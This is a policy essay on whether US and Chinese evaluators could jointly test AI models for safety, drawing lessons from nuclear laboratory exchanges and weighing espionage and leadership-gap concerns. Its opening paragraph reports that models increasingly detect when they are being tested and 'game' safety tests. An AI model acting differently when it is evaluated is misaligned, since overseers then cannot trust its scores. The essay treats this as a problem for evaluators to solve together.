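One technical problem particularly suited to joint work is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which makes a good score harder to trust. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing to noticing almost as often as American models. Evaluators in both countries need realistic tests, and they could work on them together using harmless tasks.

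### What opponents fear

The most obvious fear is theft. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to the incident channel, which would involve far less contact than joint testing. If both teams test a model that anyone can download, there are no weights to steal. The visitors would still be a risk, because China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work, and even a sincere Chinese evaluator could have to report what he learned. The 1990 test-ban protocol limited what inspectors could record because they might be spies. Evaluators could similarly decide in advance what each team receives.

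Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He evidently doesn't think this rules out cooperation, since he announced the plan to exchange testing methods. But his concern about keeping that lead does apply to elicitation, which can make a model more useful as well as easier to test.

Knight and Singer propose keeping specific tactics secret, which protects the lead but weakens the testing. A team that learns only how to organize a red team may still be bad at breaking safeguards, and its reassuring reports would then be wrong. Evaluators probably learn elicitation best by working together for weeks, so the most useful exchange would also reveal the most. None of the nuclear programs shows how to avoid this problem.

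Opponents could also object that joint tests would make Chinese institutes, and the models they approve, look more trustworthy than they are. In October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, citing supply-chain and data-security risks (Global Times, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). A joint report that praised a DeepSeek model's safeguards would not address those risks, but the company would advertise it. Chinese regulators have also historically cared most about politically sensitive content and might want a shared test to include it.

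Publishing each result would help with the first worry, because outsiders could then judge the models for themselves. The two sides could answer the second by testing only for harms that both governments recognize, such as help with a pathogen or an attack on a hospital. The results could also embarrass either side. In 1988, the American explosion appeared to break the treaty limit, but the treaty was still ratified two years later.

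The last objection comes from the nuclear history. The Cox Report suggested that China had exploited the laboratory exchange, and *Containment Breach* makes a similar charge about research that the Energy Department allowed. The evidence that weapon secrets leaked through the exchange is weak, but Chinese visitors could have learned legally how Americans organize a weapons laboratory, and that concern is harder to dismiss. An evaluation team's working habits are less useful to a rival than a weapons laboratory's, but a leading AI company's could be very useful, which is a good reason to keep joint tests out of company offices.

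Beijing has reservations too. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. These are the tools American evaluators would most like to examine. Chinese officials may also suspect that Washington wants safety rules in order to slow China down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told the Hong Kong forum that development matters above everything else.

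### Does a large gap make cooperation easier?

One argument is that rivals cooperate more easily when one is far ahead, because the leader can share older or simpler technology without giving up much, and the follower has a reason to accept the leader's terms. The main example is the satellite organization INTELSAT. When the United States and its partners founded it in 1964, the Americans were well ahead in communications satellites. They could offer other countries ground stations and cheap international calls while keeping control of the launch rockets, which resemble long-range missiles.

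But most of INTELSAT's founders were American allies. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own system, Intersputnik, so the example mainly shows how a leading country can organize its allies.

Hecker's experience with actual rivals suggests the opposite. American and Russian weapon designers had comparable arsenals and decades of testing experience, and they dealt with each other as equals. Each side also had something to learn from the other. Los Alamos, for example, paid for Russian magnetic-field generators. China's nuclear program was less advanced, so Washington worried about what the Chinese would gain, and six agencies controlled what scientists could discuss. The United States had described Permissive Action Links to the Soviet Union, but it refused to give China the same help.

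To apply either view to AI, it helps to ask which gap matters, because the evidence differs.

| What might differ | Evidence | Size of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public models | A 2.7 percent lead in Arena ratings in March 2026 | Small |
| Chips | China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to Bessent | Large, though his office gives him a reason to say so |
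| Safeguards | 94 percent harmful answers against 8 percent for an older DeepSeek model; Fangcun found version 4.1 much improved | Large for the older model, uncertain now |
| Capacity to test for catastrophic risks | Knight and Singer say China lacks the American infrastructure; Shanghai AI Lab has tested 18 models | Moderate, by their account |

The 2.7 percent comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Global Times. Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers and converts the votes into ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. If the leading model was rated about 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and people would have preferred that model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is close to parity in everyday use. The ratings do not measure hacking ability or cover unreleased models. The gap may have changed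 since March, because the new chip restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese developers.

The small lead in models would be discouraging for joint work if a wide gap helps cooperation, and encouraging if parity does. Four nuclear programs are too few to settle which, but they fit the narrower claim that the gap affects what kind of work partners can do together. Partners could run courses when one side knew much more, as at the Beijing training center, and could measure something together when both had long experience and doubted each other's numbers, as in 1988. Near-parity in public models therefore favors jointly measuring a public model. Teaching would suit the gap in testing capacity, as long as the lessons leave out elicitation.

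A narrow lead also gives Washington more to lose from a small leak. When the United States was years ahead in satellites, a rival that learned one useful technique was still years behind. An AI company that leads by a few months could lose much of its advantage from a similar leak. Parity makes the partners more useful to each other, but it also gives their security officers a better reason to refuse joint testing.

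### What to settle before starting

The 1988 experiment worked partly because the two governments disagreed about something they could measure. AI evaluators may now have a similar disagreement to test. American government research found an earlier Chinese open model far easier to misuse than American ones, and a Chinese company reports that DeepSeek has since closed much of the gap. Both teams could test one Chinese and one American open-weight model using the same published harmful requests and methods of getting past safeguards. They wouldn't need many requests, because with 50 for each model, chance alone would typically move the difference in scores by about 5 percentage points, and the reported difference was 86. The teams would be more likely to disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, so graders from both countries should score the same sample.

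Evaluators would also need written political backing. Washington never gave General Qian a letter calling the laboratory exchange legal and useful to both countries, but writing one would have been much easier at the start than later. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could approve a short statement of this kind. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so he would probably accept a one-time technical comparison more readily than a joint safety body.

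A treaty would protect the work best, since the missile inspections required by treaty survived the 2014 quarrel and the optional laboratory work didn't. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. Until then, the practical substitute is for institutes to run the test with little publicity, perhaps with help from a third country. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each side. The institutes should not keep the test secret, however, because a hidden exchange would look much worse if a congressional committee found it. Even friendly competitors find this kind of work hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models earlier in the year.

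Finally, the partners should expect a spy scandal, even if no one in the project is a spy. Such a scandal has already tested the official dialogue. By November 10, *The New York Times* had reported that American security services suspected that a businesswoman in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Washington then tightened its chip controls, but the Shenzhen summit went ahead, and Bessent said the matter did not come up there. The dialogue survived more easily than the laboratory exchange did in 1999, though the accusations concerned a chip company, not the officials or evaluators in the talks.

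Under a simple plan, each government would assess the risks and benefits before the first test. The Cox committee complained that nobody had done this for the laboratory exchanges. The teams would keep a shared record of every file, question and visitor, so that if a secret later leaked, investigators could check whether it had been part of the project. The governments would also agree which activities to suspend after an accusation. For example, visits could stop the same day while both teams continued to publish results from models that anyone can download.
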